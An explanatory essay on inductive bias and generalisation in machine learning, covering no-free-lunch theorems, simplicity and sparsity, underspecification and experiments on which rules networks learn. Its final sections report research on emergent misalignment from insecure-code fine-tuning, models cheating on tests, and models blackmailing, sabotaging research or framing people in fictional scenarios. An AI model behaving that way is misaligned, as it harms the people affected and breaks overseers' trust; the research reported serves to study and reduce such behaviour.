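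David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, turn this into a statement about algorithms. Draw a process uniformly at random from all possible processes on a finite set of inputs with two labels. Draw training data from that process, run the algorithm, and measure its error on inputs outside the training data. For every algorithm $A$ and every sample size smaller than the number of inputs, the expected error is

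$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim U,\;S\sim D^n}\big[L_{D\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12,$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution over processes, $D$ is the process drawn, $S$ is the training data and $L_{D\setminus S}$ is the error outside the training data. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the worst score. He was careful to add that he wasn't claiming the two work equally well in practice.

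### Is the uniform average fair?

A uniform average is a strong assumption, although it can look like no assumption at all. If all labellings are equally likely, each unseen label is a fair coin toss whatever the seen labels are. If someone tries 990 of 1,000 kinds of bowl and finds none tasty, the chance that the next kind is tasty is still 50%. More than 99.8% of all labellings of 1,000 kinds make between 450 and 550 of them tasty, so under this assumption a long run of identical labels almost never happens. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible." It isn't surprising that all learners do equally well there.

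Other ways of averaging give different results. Suppose the process first draws a share of tasty kinds, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and then makes each kind tasty with that probability. After six kinds, none of them tasty, the chance that the next is not tasty is 7/8, by Laplace's rule of succession. The learner that predicts "not tasty" for both untried kinds then has an average error of 12.5%, and the learner that predicts "tasty" for both has 87.5%. This weighting is an assumption, and so is the uniform weighting that the claim that all algorithms are equal depends on.

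Wolpert replied that as many weightings favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the other way round, so the uniform weighting is the average case, and anyone who prefers A has to show that the real weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument has the same problem, because it still relies on a uniform average, now over weightings. They also question what a probability distribution over possible processes would represent. If it describes someone's beliefs, a uniform distribution needs defending like any other, and they see little reason to think that the processes in the universe are drawn from a distribution.

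I find this convincing as an objection to "all algorithms are equivalent".

A much weaker claim than the one about averages is enough for the argument's conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this one instead: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a process on which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. It involves no weighting. In the oatmeal example, if both are tasty, the learner that predicts "not tasty" for both gets both wrong, while the opposite learner gets both right. A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David covers the general case. If the training sample is at most half the size of the set of possible inputs, then for every algorithm there is a process on which its expected error, including on inputs it has seen, is above 25%, while another algorithm makes no errors.

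So anyone who trusts the first learner about the two untried bowls must think it unlikely that both are tasty. That is an assumption about the process, and the six labels alone don't show that it's true. Some such assumptions may still be better than others.

### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the argument also misdescribes most algorithms. It treats an algorithm as a function from data to a rule. But ERM also needs a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules, and Bayesian learning needs a prior, which gives each candidate a probability before any data arrive. They call such algorithms model-dependent, where the model is the class or the prior. Most of the inductive bias is in the model, which the user chooses separately for each problem.

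This makes it possible to ask whether an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives. For a finite class and $n$ i.i.d. examples, the expected risk of the rule that ERM picks exceeds the risk of the best rule in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1.9 percentage points, and with a million candidates it is only 2.6. It holds for every distribution the examples might come from. Anti-ERM, which picks the rule with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. A simple form of cross-validation, which trains $m$ algorithms on half the data and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half, has a similar guarantee. Its expected risk is at most $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ above that of the best of the $m$ algorithms trained on half the data. This is a good reason to prefer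 cross-validation to anti-cross-validation, whatever the candidates are.

Some algorithms have their bias built in. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new input from the labels of the most similar training examples. It needs no class of candidate rules, but it does need a measure of distance, and it works well only if inputs that are close by that measure tend to share a label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the model and the method are much harder to separate in neural networks.

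Their defence leaves two things unjustified. One is the model, the class of rules ERM chooses from. If every rule in the class is bad, ERM reliably finds the least bad one. Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that simpler classes, meaning those that can produce fewer patterns of labels, have better guarantees. But the guarantee is only relative to other rules in the same class, so anyone who shrinks the class needs a reason to think it still contains a good rule.

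The other is the assumption that training examples and future cases come from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore can't help us choose between the shape rule and the background rule for the cow on sand, because both have zero risk on the training distribution.

### Local facts instead of universal rules

Every induction, including one used to justify the model, needs some assumption. It doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks this logical mistake underlies Hume's apparent conclusion that all induction depends on one principle, that nature is uniform.

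John Norton develops this into what he calls a material theory of induction, in which facts about the subject matter justify an induction and no universal rule does. For example, if a few samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, that is good evidence that all bismuth does, but the same observation about a few samples of wax is poor evidence about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is a chemical element, whose samples generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. Likewise, the fact that justifies a prediction about a cow on sand is how the cow and camel photographs got their labels.

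Norton goes further and rejects all universal formal schemes for induction, including the Bayesian one, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the general algorithm and put the local facts into its model. On either view, someone choosing an algorithm should find out how the particular dataset came about.

Neither view gets rid of Hume's problem. We know from earlier inductions that elements have uniform properties, but those inductions relied on other facts, which we also learned by induction, and so on. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less worrying than a single untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they note that the regress soon leads from questions about machine learning to the ordinary problem of induction.

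### A general preference for simplicity

Other researchers still hope to find a bias that suits nearly every problem, usually a preference for simplicity. In a 2024 position paper that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real datasets and machine learning models share "low-complexity structure", and that this lets a single class of models generalise across many domains. Complexity is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. If real processes mostly have short programs, the uniform average over processes gives nearly all its weight to ones we will never encounter.

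Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general version of this bias in 1964. His method treats every possible program as a predictor and gives a program of $L$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-L}$. It predicts with the weighted average, shifting weight towards programs that have predicted well. The loss on each prediction, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The average's total loss exceeds that of any $L$-bit program by at most $L$ bits, however long the data continue. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess over a million predictions is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

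No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gives at most 50%. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence, although the sequence is computable and a program that generates it would predict it perfectly.

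A more basic difficulty is that "simple" depends on the language in which we describe things. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, so that the only numbers are 0 to 18. An unknown function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. Most people would guess $f(x)=x$, which gives 0 at 0. But

$$f(x) = x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

also fits and gives 9 at 0. One might favour the first because it belongs to a small class, the 361 straight lines $a_1x+a_0$. But the second also belongs to a class of 361 functions, namely $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. That class looks rigged, and someone who had seen the data could easily have rigged it. Still, the counting treats the two classes alike, and we need some other reason to prefer the lines. In general, any probability distribution over hypotheses amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design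 a code that gives the likelier hypotheses shorter descriptions.

The standard reply is that the choice of programming language matters only up to a constant, because a fixed-length interpreter lets a program in one language run in another. Sterkenburg accepts this for a fixed pair of languages as the data grow. But for a single dataset, the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages you compare. He also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method is reliable. The method is reliable because every predictor in the mixture has some positive weight, which would also be true with other weights.

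Ebtekar and colleagues argue that defending simplicity by its track record is another induction, from past problems to the next one, and that the same counting applies to it. Their example is a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number $x$, and only the creatures whose function returns $x$ survive. If the first generation contains every possible function equally often, then after the numbers 4, 8 and 11 the survivors are all correct on those three, but only one in 19 of them survives a fourth, which is no better than chance. Evolution can improve on this only if the first generation has more of some functions than others, as it would if simple chemical circuits form more often than complicated ones.

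Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a program is for someone who can use all the information they already have. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that that predictor's code contains information about the data that the method lacked. This is a sensible way to choose the language, but it means that background knowledge, including any knowledge of the process, now enters through the language. The guarantee is also only comparative, so the method might predict badly when every accessible alternative also predicts badly.

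### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Suppose everyone agrees on a language, and in that language the background rule is 20 bits shorter than the shape rule. Solomonoff's weights then favour the background rule by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million to one. More photographs of cows on grass don't change that ratio, because both rules predict them equally well. The predictor therefore labels the first cow on sand "camel" with near certainty. This mistake adds about 20 bits of log loss, which is within the guarantee. The correct label would rule out the background rule at once, but the mistakes continue if nobody supplies labels once the predictor is in use.

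*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on all training inputs and has a shorter description. In one example, the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. The training data are all binary strings of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else can be shorter than one that compares the two halves. It makes no errors on the training data but wrongly rejects 000111.

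The usual mathematical case for short rules doesn't exclude this. If a rule with a description of $L$ bits makes no errors on $n$ i.i.d. examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error on further examples from the same distribution is at most

$$\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 100 bits, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.7%. The shortcut has a slightly better bound than the intended rule because its description is shorter. The bound applies only to the distribution the examples came from.

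Yang and colleagues compare two ways of training a language model to work through nested calculations. One model reads the whole record of the calculation so far, and the other reads only the subproblem it is currently solving. Suppose a rule for the whole record fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule for subproblems alone. They prove that this rule must answer some familiar subproblem differently when the surrounding text changes. Otherwise it would also fit subproblems alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer. They then planted six shortcuts that depend on surrounding text in training data, and tested the models on problems where those shortcuts fail. The answers of the model that read the whole record matched the shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases.

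Hiding the surrounding text prevented most of these errors. But this worked because the experimenters knew that the answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem. In a task where the surrounding text mattered, the same restriction would remove information the model needs.

### Sparse rules

Aaronson and colleagues propose a narrower definition of simplicity and prove a guarantee for it that does extend to other distributions. Each input is a list of $n$ features, and a rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of them.

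Their treatment of grue uses two features, the time $t$ and a number $e$ that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule should return 1 for green and 0 for blue. All the training examples come from before some time $T$. The green rule returns $e$, so it needs only one feature and is 1-sparse. The grue rule returns $e$ before $T$ and $1-e$ afterwards, so it needs both features, and a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules can't choose it.

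In their other example, the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. One rule reports the animal. A second rule does the same if the pixel is red, but reports the opposite animal if it is yellow. Both are perfect in training, but the second is always wrong when the pixel is yellow. Again, the bad rule uses one more feature than the good one.

For the theorem, let $f$ be the true rule and assume that it is $k$-sparse. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the allowed rules on $k$ features, which is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. (If the features are yes-or-no and all rules are allowed, $d$ is $2^k$.) Then there is a constant $C$ such that with

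$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every allowed $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits all the examples has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, both on the training distribution and on any test distribution that matches it on the features used by $f$ or $h$. The other features can change in any way at all.

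The term $k\log n$ arises because the $k$ features that matter are unknown, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them. It grows slowly with $n$. For $k=3$, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it, from about 21 to about 41 with natural logarithms.

The guarantee carries over because whether $f$ and $h$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, the two rules disagree equally often in both. The usual theory for a single distribution then bounds how often they disagree.

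It wouldn't be enough for the distributions to match on the features of the true rule alone. In the cat and dog example the true rule uses only the animal, and the mix of animals can be identical in training and testing. If the learner returned the rule that also reads the pixel, a change in the pixel would still make it wrong every time. (An exact match isn't necessary. A second version of the theorem allows some difference, at the cost of more examples, as long as nothing common in testing was too rare in training.)

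The condition on $d$ also matters in the grue example. If each training example has a different time, a rule could fit them all by listing the times at which the object was green. That rule uses only one feature, so it is 1-sparse. The theorem excludes it only if the allowed rules have a limited VC dimension, and a class containing every such list would not have one.

For example, Aaronson and colleagues trained models to predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. They varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 columns of census data a model uses. Accuracy, averaged over the two income groups, changed as follows.

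| Columns used (average) | California, held-out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns score almost the same on the held-out test in California, but differ by more than nine points in Texas. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This result is consistent with the theorem but does not test it, because the theorem requires the columns' joint distribution to match and the researchers compared the columns one at a time. Nobody knows which columns the true rule uses, either.

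### Who chooses the features?

Goodman's reply also applies to sparsity. If we replace the feature $e$ with a feature $g$ that equals $e$ before $T$ and $1-e$ afterwards, the grue rule returns $g$ and is therefore 1-sparse, while the green rule depends on both $g$ and $t$. A learner that prefers sparse rules will then predict blue emeralds.

Aaronson and colleagues accept that some features have to be treated as basic. They start from the premise that the world reaches us through "distinguished features", such as sight and hearing. One could add that a camera can register colour without a clock, which makes $e$ a more natural feature than $g$. That seems right, but it is a fact about cameras that we know from experience, which is the sort of local fact Norton has in mind.

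There is an answer to a milder form of the problem, in which the same information is spread over different coordinates, as when someone rotates the axes. Here a rule may depend on a few weighted sums of the features, and the training and test data must match on those sums. However, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$. This answer doesn't help with grue, because turning $e$ into $g$ is not a linear change.

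The choice of features also affects which rule a preference for sparsity favours in the cow and camel case. If the features are "shape" and "ground", the shape rule and the background rule are both 1-sparse, so the preference can't separate them. If the features are pixels, a single pixel near the bottom edge may be enough to tell grass from sand, while recognising a cow takes a great many. The preference would then favour the background rule, which fails on a cow in the desert.

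## What trained networks learn when the data fit several rules

A preference for short or sparse rules can favour a rule based on the background over one based on the cow, but a neural network doesn't search for the shortest or sparsest rule. Training starts with random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them in small steps until the network's answers fit the examples. The network's inductive bias comes from this whole procedure, and no general theory predicts which of several fitting rules it will learn. Researchers therefore train many networks on the same ambiguous data and test each one on other inputs.

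### Equal scores, different networks

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data. This matters when those models behave differently on other data. The definition comes from D’Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, whereas observational equivalence is a property of processes, and either can occur without the other. The two programs that relate exercise to mood are observationally equivalent, but a procedure that always returns "exercise affects mood" isn't underspecified, because its answer never varies, even if that answer is wrong. A procedure that trains on sharp photographs of dogs can return many networks that differ in how they classify blurred ones, even though nobody seriously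 doubts how the photographs get their labels or that a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

The two problems can also occur together. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early infections grow at a daily rate of $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but very little else. Both $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ give a rate of 0.2, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for $D$. Outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious would have determined $D$, and therefore the forecast.

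Their best-known experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from shared pretrained weights, varying the seed and how they initialised the final stage of training. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

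| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among ResNet-50 copies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in picking the better copies, because its correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images was too weak to distinguish from zero.

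The seed explains why some copies did worse than others on pixelated images, but underspecification doesn't explain the much larger fall in average accuracy from 76% to 20%. All the copies did badly, so the cause of that fall was common to the whole procedure.

D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The marks can reflect information that the photograph doesn't otherwise show, so a model that ignores them loses accuracy. Retraining with a new seed wouldn't help, because using the ink would still improve accuracy. In an underspecified procedure, a model with the right behaviour may be just as accurate as the others, but nothing makes the procedure return it.

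Besides the seed, the choice of input variables can also be arbitrary. Genetic predictors often include only one variant from each cluster of variants that people nearly always inherit together. D'Amour and colleagues made this choice in 1,000 different ways for a model that predicts pressure inside the eye. The resulting models were about equally accurate for British people in the UK Biobank, but their accuracy varied much more for the "non-British" group. The correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so picking the most accurate model on British data would have been a poor way to find one that worked for the other group.

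Retraining with new seeds finds only some of the models that a procedure could return, and methods that search for diverse models may find others. Retraining also doesn't show what rule each model follows, because nobody has a short list of rules for classifying photographs. To study which rule a model learns, researchers have built datasets that fit at least two known rules.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

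In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets as "true" or "false". In the training data, true strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, such as (()). False strings had unequal numbers. A network could therefore fit these data by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The test used 1,000 strings such as )(, which have equal numbers but are not properly nested. A network that used the counting rule would classify these as true, while one that used the nesting rule would classify them as false.

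The researchers trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. Attention heads are components that control how much each position in the input contributes, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kind seen in training.

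On the test strings, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the others were less consistent. Depth made a large difference. Of the 66 networks that always followed the counting rule, 61 had one layer, none had two, and five had three. Two-layer networks tended most towards the nesting rule. The number of attention heads per layer had no detectable effect.

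Weight decay also affected which rule the networks learned, moving those with one or three layers towards counting and those with two layers towards nesting. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network. With all other settings fixed, changing the random seed for the starting weights or for the order of the examples could shift accuracy under the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

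Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither of the intended rules. They classified a test string as true only if it began with an opening bracket. This rule gets about half of the false strings in the training data wrong, but the networks classified familiar strings correctly and used the first bracket only for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it on the kinds of strings they were trained on. All eighteen had trained without weight decay, which fits that explanation, because weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help. The case resembles grue, because the networks behave one way inside the range of the data and another way outside it. A list of the natural rules that fit the data can therefore miss what a network will do.

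Li and colleagues used a network's training settings to predict which rule it had learned, without testing it on the unfamiliar strings. They fitted a predictor to 150 networks and tried it on the other 120. Given one randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule and one that doesn't, the predictor ranked them correctly 95% of the time. But when they left every network with a particular depth and weight decay out of the fitting, and then made predictions for those networks, the figure fell to 54%, about the same as guessing. The predictor had learned which settings go with which rule, and this didn't help with settings it had never seen.

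The other way is to look inside the network. In some attention heads, the weights separate the positions where more brackets have closed than opened from the rest, which is the information a nesting rule needs. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule, though 32% of those that mostly followed it had no such head. For unseen combinations of depth and weight decay, ranking pairs of networks by whether they had such a head gave the correct order 73% of the time.

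The most common type of these heads does not seem to carry out the nesting rule, though its presence is a sign that a network follows the rule. When Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, networks in which that type was active on the test strings followed the rule more often. This illustrates the difference between observing a variable and setting it.

They found a similar split in 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("doesn't") or the main one ("does"). In every training sentence, the first auxiliary was also the main one. The models had the same architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, but some learned to move the first auxiliary and others the main one.

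### Two multiplication tables

An experiment from February 2025 shows what can happen when both intended rules are hard to find. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and combining any two in sequence gives one of the same 120. The results fill a table with $120\times120=14{,}400$ cells. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and another group's table, on the same 120 elements, agrees with this one in 7,920 cells, or 55%. The researchers trained 100 small networks on exactly those cells, varying only the starting weights.

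About 90 of the networks learned neither table. Roughly four completed the shuffling table and six completed the other, which is too few to say that either was favoured. The researchers then trained 10,000 networks on two smaller groups, with 24 elements each. Of these networks, 93% learned neither table, 6.5% learned the table for shuffling four cards, and 0.5% learned the other. The networks therefore learned the shuffling table 13 times as often, even though both tables fit every training example.

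The networks that learned neither table may still have generalised. In a separate test with the larger pair, networks trained on a random 60% of the cells where the tables agree always filled in the other 40% correctly, so they would all have scored full marks on a held-out test. They differed only in the cells where the tables disagree, and there most networks produced answers that matched neither table.

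The researchers hoped to find a measure of complexity that would predict the outcome. Networks that learned the favoured table tended to have a lower final training loss, smaller weights, and a lower value of a measure that roughly counts how many independent adjustments a network's solution depends on. This is some evidence that training favours simple solutions. But the training loss was correlated with both of the other measures, so the experiment can't show which of the three matters, and many networks with low values had learned neither table. The researchers also couldn't find a measure of the groups themselves that predicted which table the networks would learn for every pair. With one pair, the networks learned only the table in which the order of the two elements makes no difference, and with another pair they learned neither.

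A network that has learned the intended rule can partly lose it if further training uses only data that also fit another rule. In another test, the researchers trained networks on a random sample from the whole shuffling table until the networks had learned all of it, then continued training them on only the cells where the two tables agree. About 7% of these networks partly lost the shuffling table, although they still got every shared cell right.

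### Colour, shape or something else

In the bracket and table experiments, the researchers knew which rules they were looking for. Testing for a plausible pair of rules can mislead, as an experiment on colour and shape shows. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem, which suggests that they had learned "go to the yellow thing" rather than "go to the line".

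Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze, where training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The random seed changed both the starting weights and the training mazes. They counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in about 80% of trials, because even an agent looking for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time.

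Most of their first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. An observer who saw only the first test would say that these agents choose by colour, but might say that many choose by shape after seeing only the second.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek base their explanation on how the agents receive images. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. During training, an agent could therefore find the yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses only the green grid can detect both the green line and the yellow gem, so the shape may affect which one it goes to. If the line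 is red, this agent can detect only the gem.

To test this, they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, which removed the colour imbalance in the original backgrounds. The difference between the results for red and green lines mostly disappeared, as the explanation predicts. They also measured how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red one, which should indicate the grid it uses. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which is good evidence for the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

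In a last experiment, they trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze efficiently. Someone who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed this behaviour. It's hard to say how often such rare outcomes occur in large models, which are too expensive to train 512 times.

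### The same code for a different reason

The networks in these experiments began with random weights. A language model that has already learned a great deal about people, text and computer programs can apply that knowledge to an ambiguous dataset, so the examples can also be ambiguous about why someone would write them.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller dataset. In this dataset, users asked for programming help and the assistant replied with code that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also started giving harmful answers, some of them hostile to humanity, to unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it didn't arise from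 secure code or from insecure code presented as educational.

The educational version is the important comparison because the assistant still writes insecure code, but the request now supplies an innocent reason for it. A calculation with invented numbers shows why that could matter. Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious. When someone asks for ordinary help, a malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time and a well-meaning one 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 48%. But if the user asks for insecure code for a class, and both kinds of assistant provide it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%, because the code is equally likely to come from either kind.

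Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a technique. They precede each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and omit the instruction when they use the model. Their simplest dataset contains correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on it learns both habits. If the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" precedes every example, the model nearly always replies in English, but often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals has the opposite effect. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Spanish instruction led to English replies in capitals, which never appeared in the training data, 35% of the time with one neutral prompt and 75% with another.

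For emergent misalignment, the researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, without that instruction, and another model scored the answers. Misaligned answers became much rarer, but the model still wrote insecure code. The same instruction also reduced misalignment from a dataset of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and from one containing only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had unexpectedly caused some misalignment.

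Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report similar results for programs that cheat on tests, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They changed the training prompts to ask for a solution written just to pass the tests, which reduced how much the model learned to cheat when nobody asked it to. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that the technique also works on models whose earlier training data was selected to encourage good behaviour, without measurable interference between the two methods.

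### What does the added text do?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. For a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to answer in Spanish, one step of training changes the score behind that choice by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the training answer. Without an instruction, $p$ might be 0.01, so $1-p$ is 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, $p$ might be 0.95, so $1-p$ is 0.05 and the change is about twenty times smaller. The model still gives capitals a low probability, so it still learns to use them.

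They tested this idea by teaching a model an invented fact. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it further on German answers. When "You are Alice" came before those answers, the model still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When a general instruction to be helpful came before them instead, the model switched to German even as Bob. "You are Alice" did not have this effect on a model that hadn't first learned that Alice speaks German. So the phrase works because of what the model already associates with it. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters, however, "You are Alice" was much less effective than a direct instruction.

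The comparisons with secure and educational code can't rule out a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. They do show that neither fine-tuning nor flawed code is enough by itself, because fine-tuning on secure code doesn't produce the effect, and neither does fine-tuning on the educational version, which also contains flawed code. But surprising examples may change a model more and therefore do more damage to its safety training. A request for insecure code makes insecure code less surprising, so this explanation would predict the same results without assuming that the model infers anything about malice.

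The model may instead learn the unwanted behaviour as usual but tie it to the wording it saw in training. The behaviour would then seem to be gone only because the test lacks that wording. Something like this happened with the educational version, a control that seemed to prevent misalignment but partly just hid it. Models trained on it gave no misaligned answers with the default prompt. But when Tan and colleagues added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of the answers were misaligned, although the original model gave none with the same sentence.

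The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines this explanation in seven setups. It reports that tying behaviour to the prompt can also weaken habits the trainers want to keep. Varying the wording of the instruction during training reduces this problem and can restore the wanted habit, but it also restores some of the unwanted one. Some of the apparent success of inoculation therefore comes from the difference between the training prompt and the test prompt.

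The meaning of the instruction also matters, so distinctive text alone probably isn't the whole explanation. One of Tan and colleagues' instructions described a model whose code often has a subtle error, and it worked. A placebo with nearly the same wording, but no mention of errors, did not. If the model could tie its behaviour to any distinctive text, the placebo should have worked too.

Even so, the model may not be using the instruction as a reason the way a person would. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls. Afterwards it named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Training with an instruction to love owls prevented this increase, but so did an instruction to hate owls, while an instruction to love birds did not. Hating owls is a poor explanation for data from a model told to love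 them, so mentioning the word "owl" seems to matter more here than correctly describing where the data came from.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Good behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose every training example shows an AI refusing to blackmail someone. It might have refused because blackmail is wrong, because it never considered the option, or because the situation looked like a test. Each reason would lead to different behaviour in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes relevant experiments at the AI company Anthropic, most of them with its model Claude Sonnet 4.

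In each test, the model was in charge of a fictional task and could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The original model did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

The researchers next produced new good answers by giving the model an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and then removed the instruction before training. The answers still showed an AI that refused to do wrong, but they discussed its values and reasons more. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

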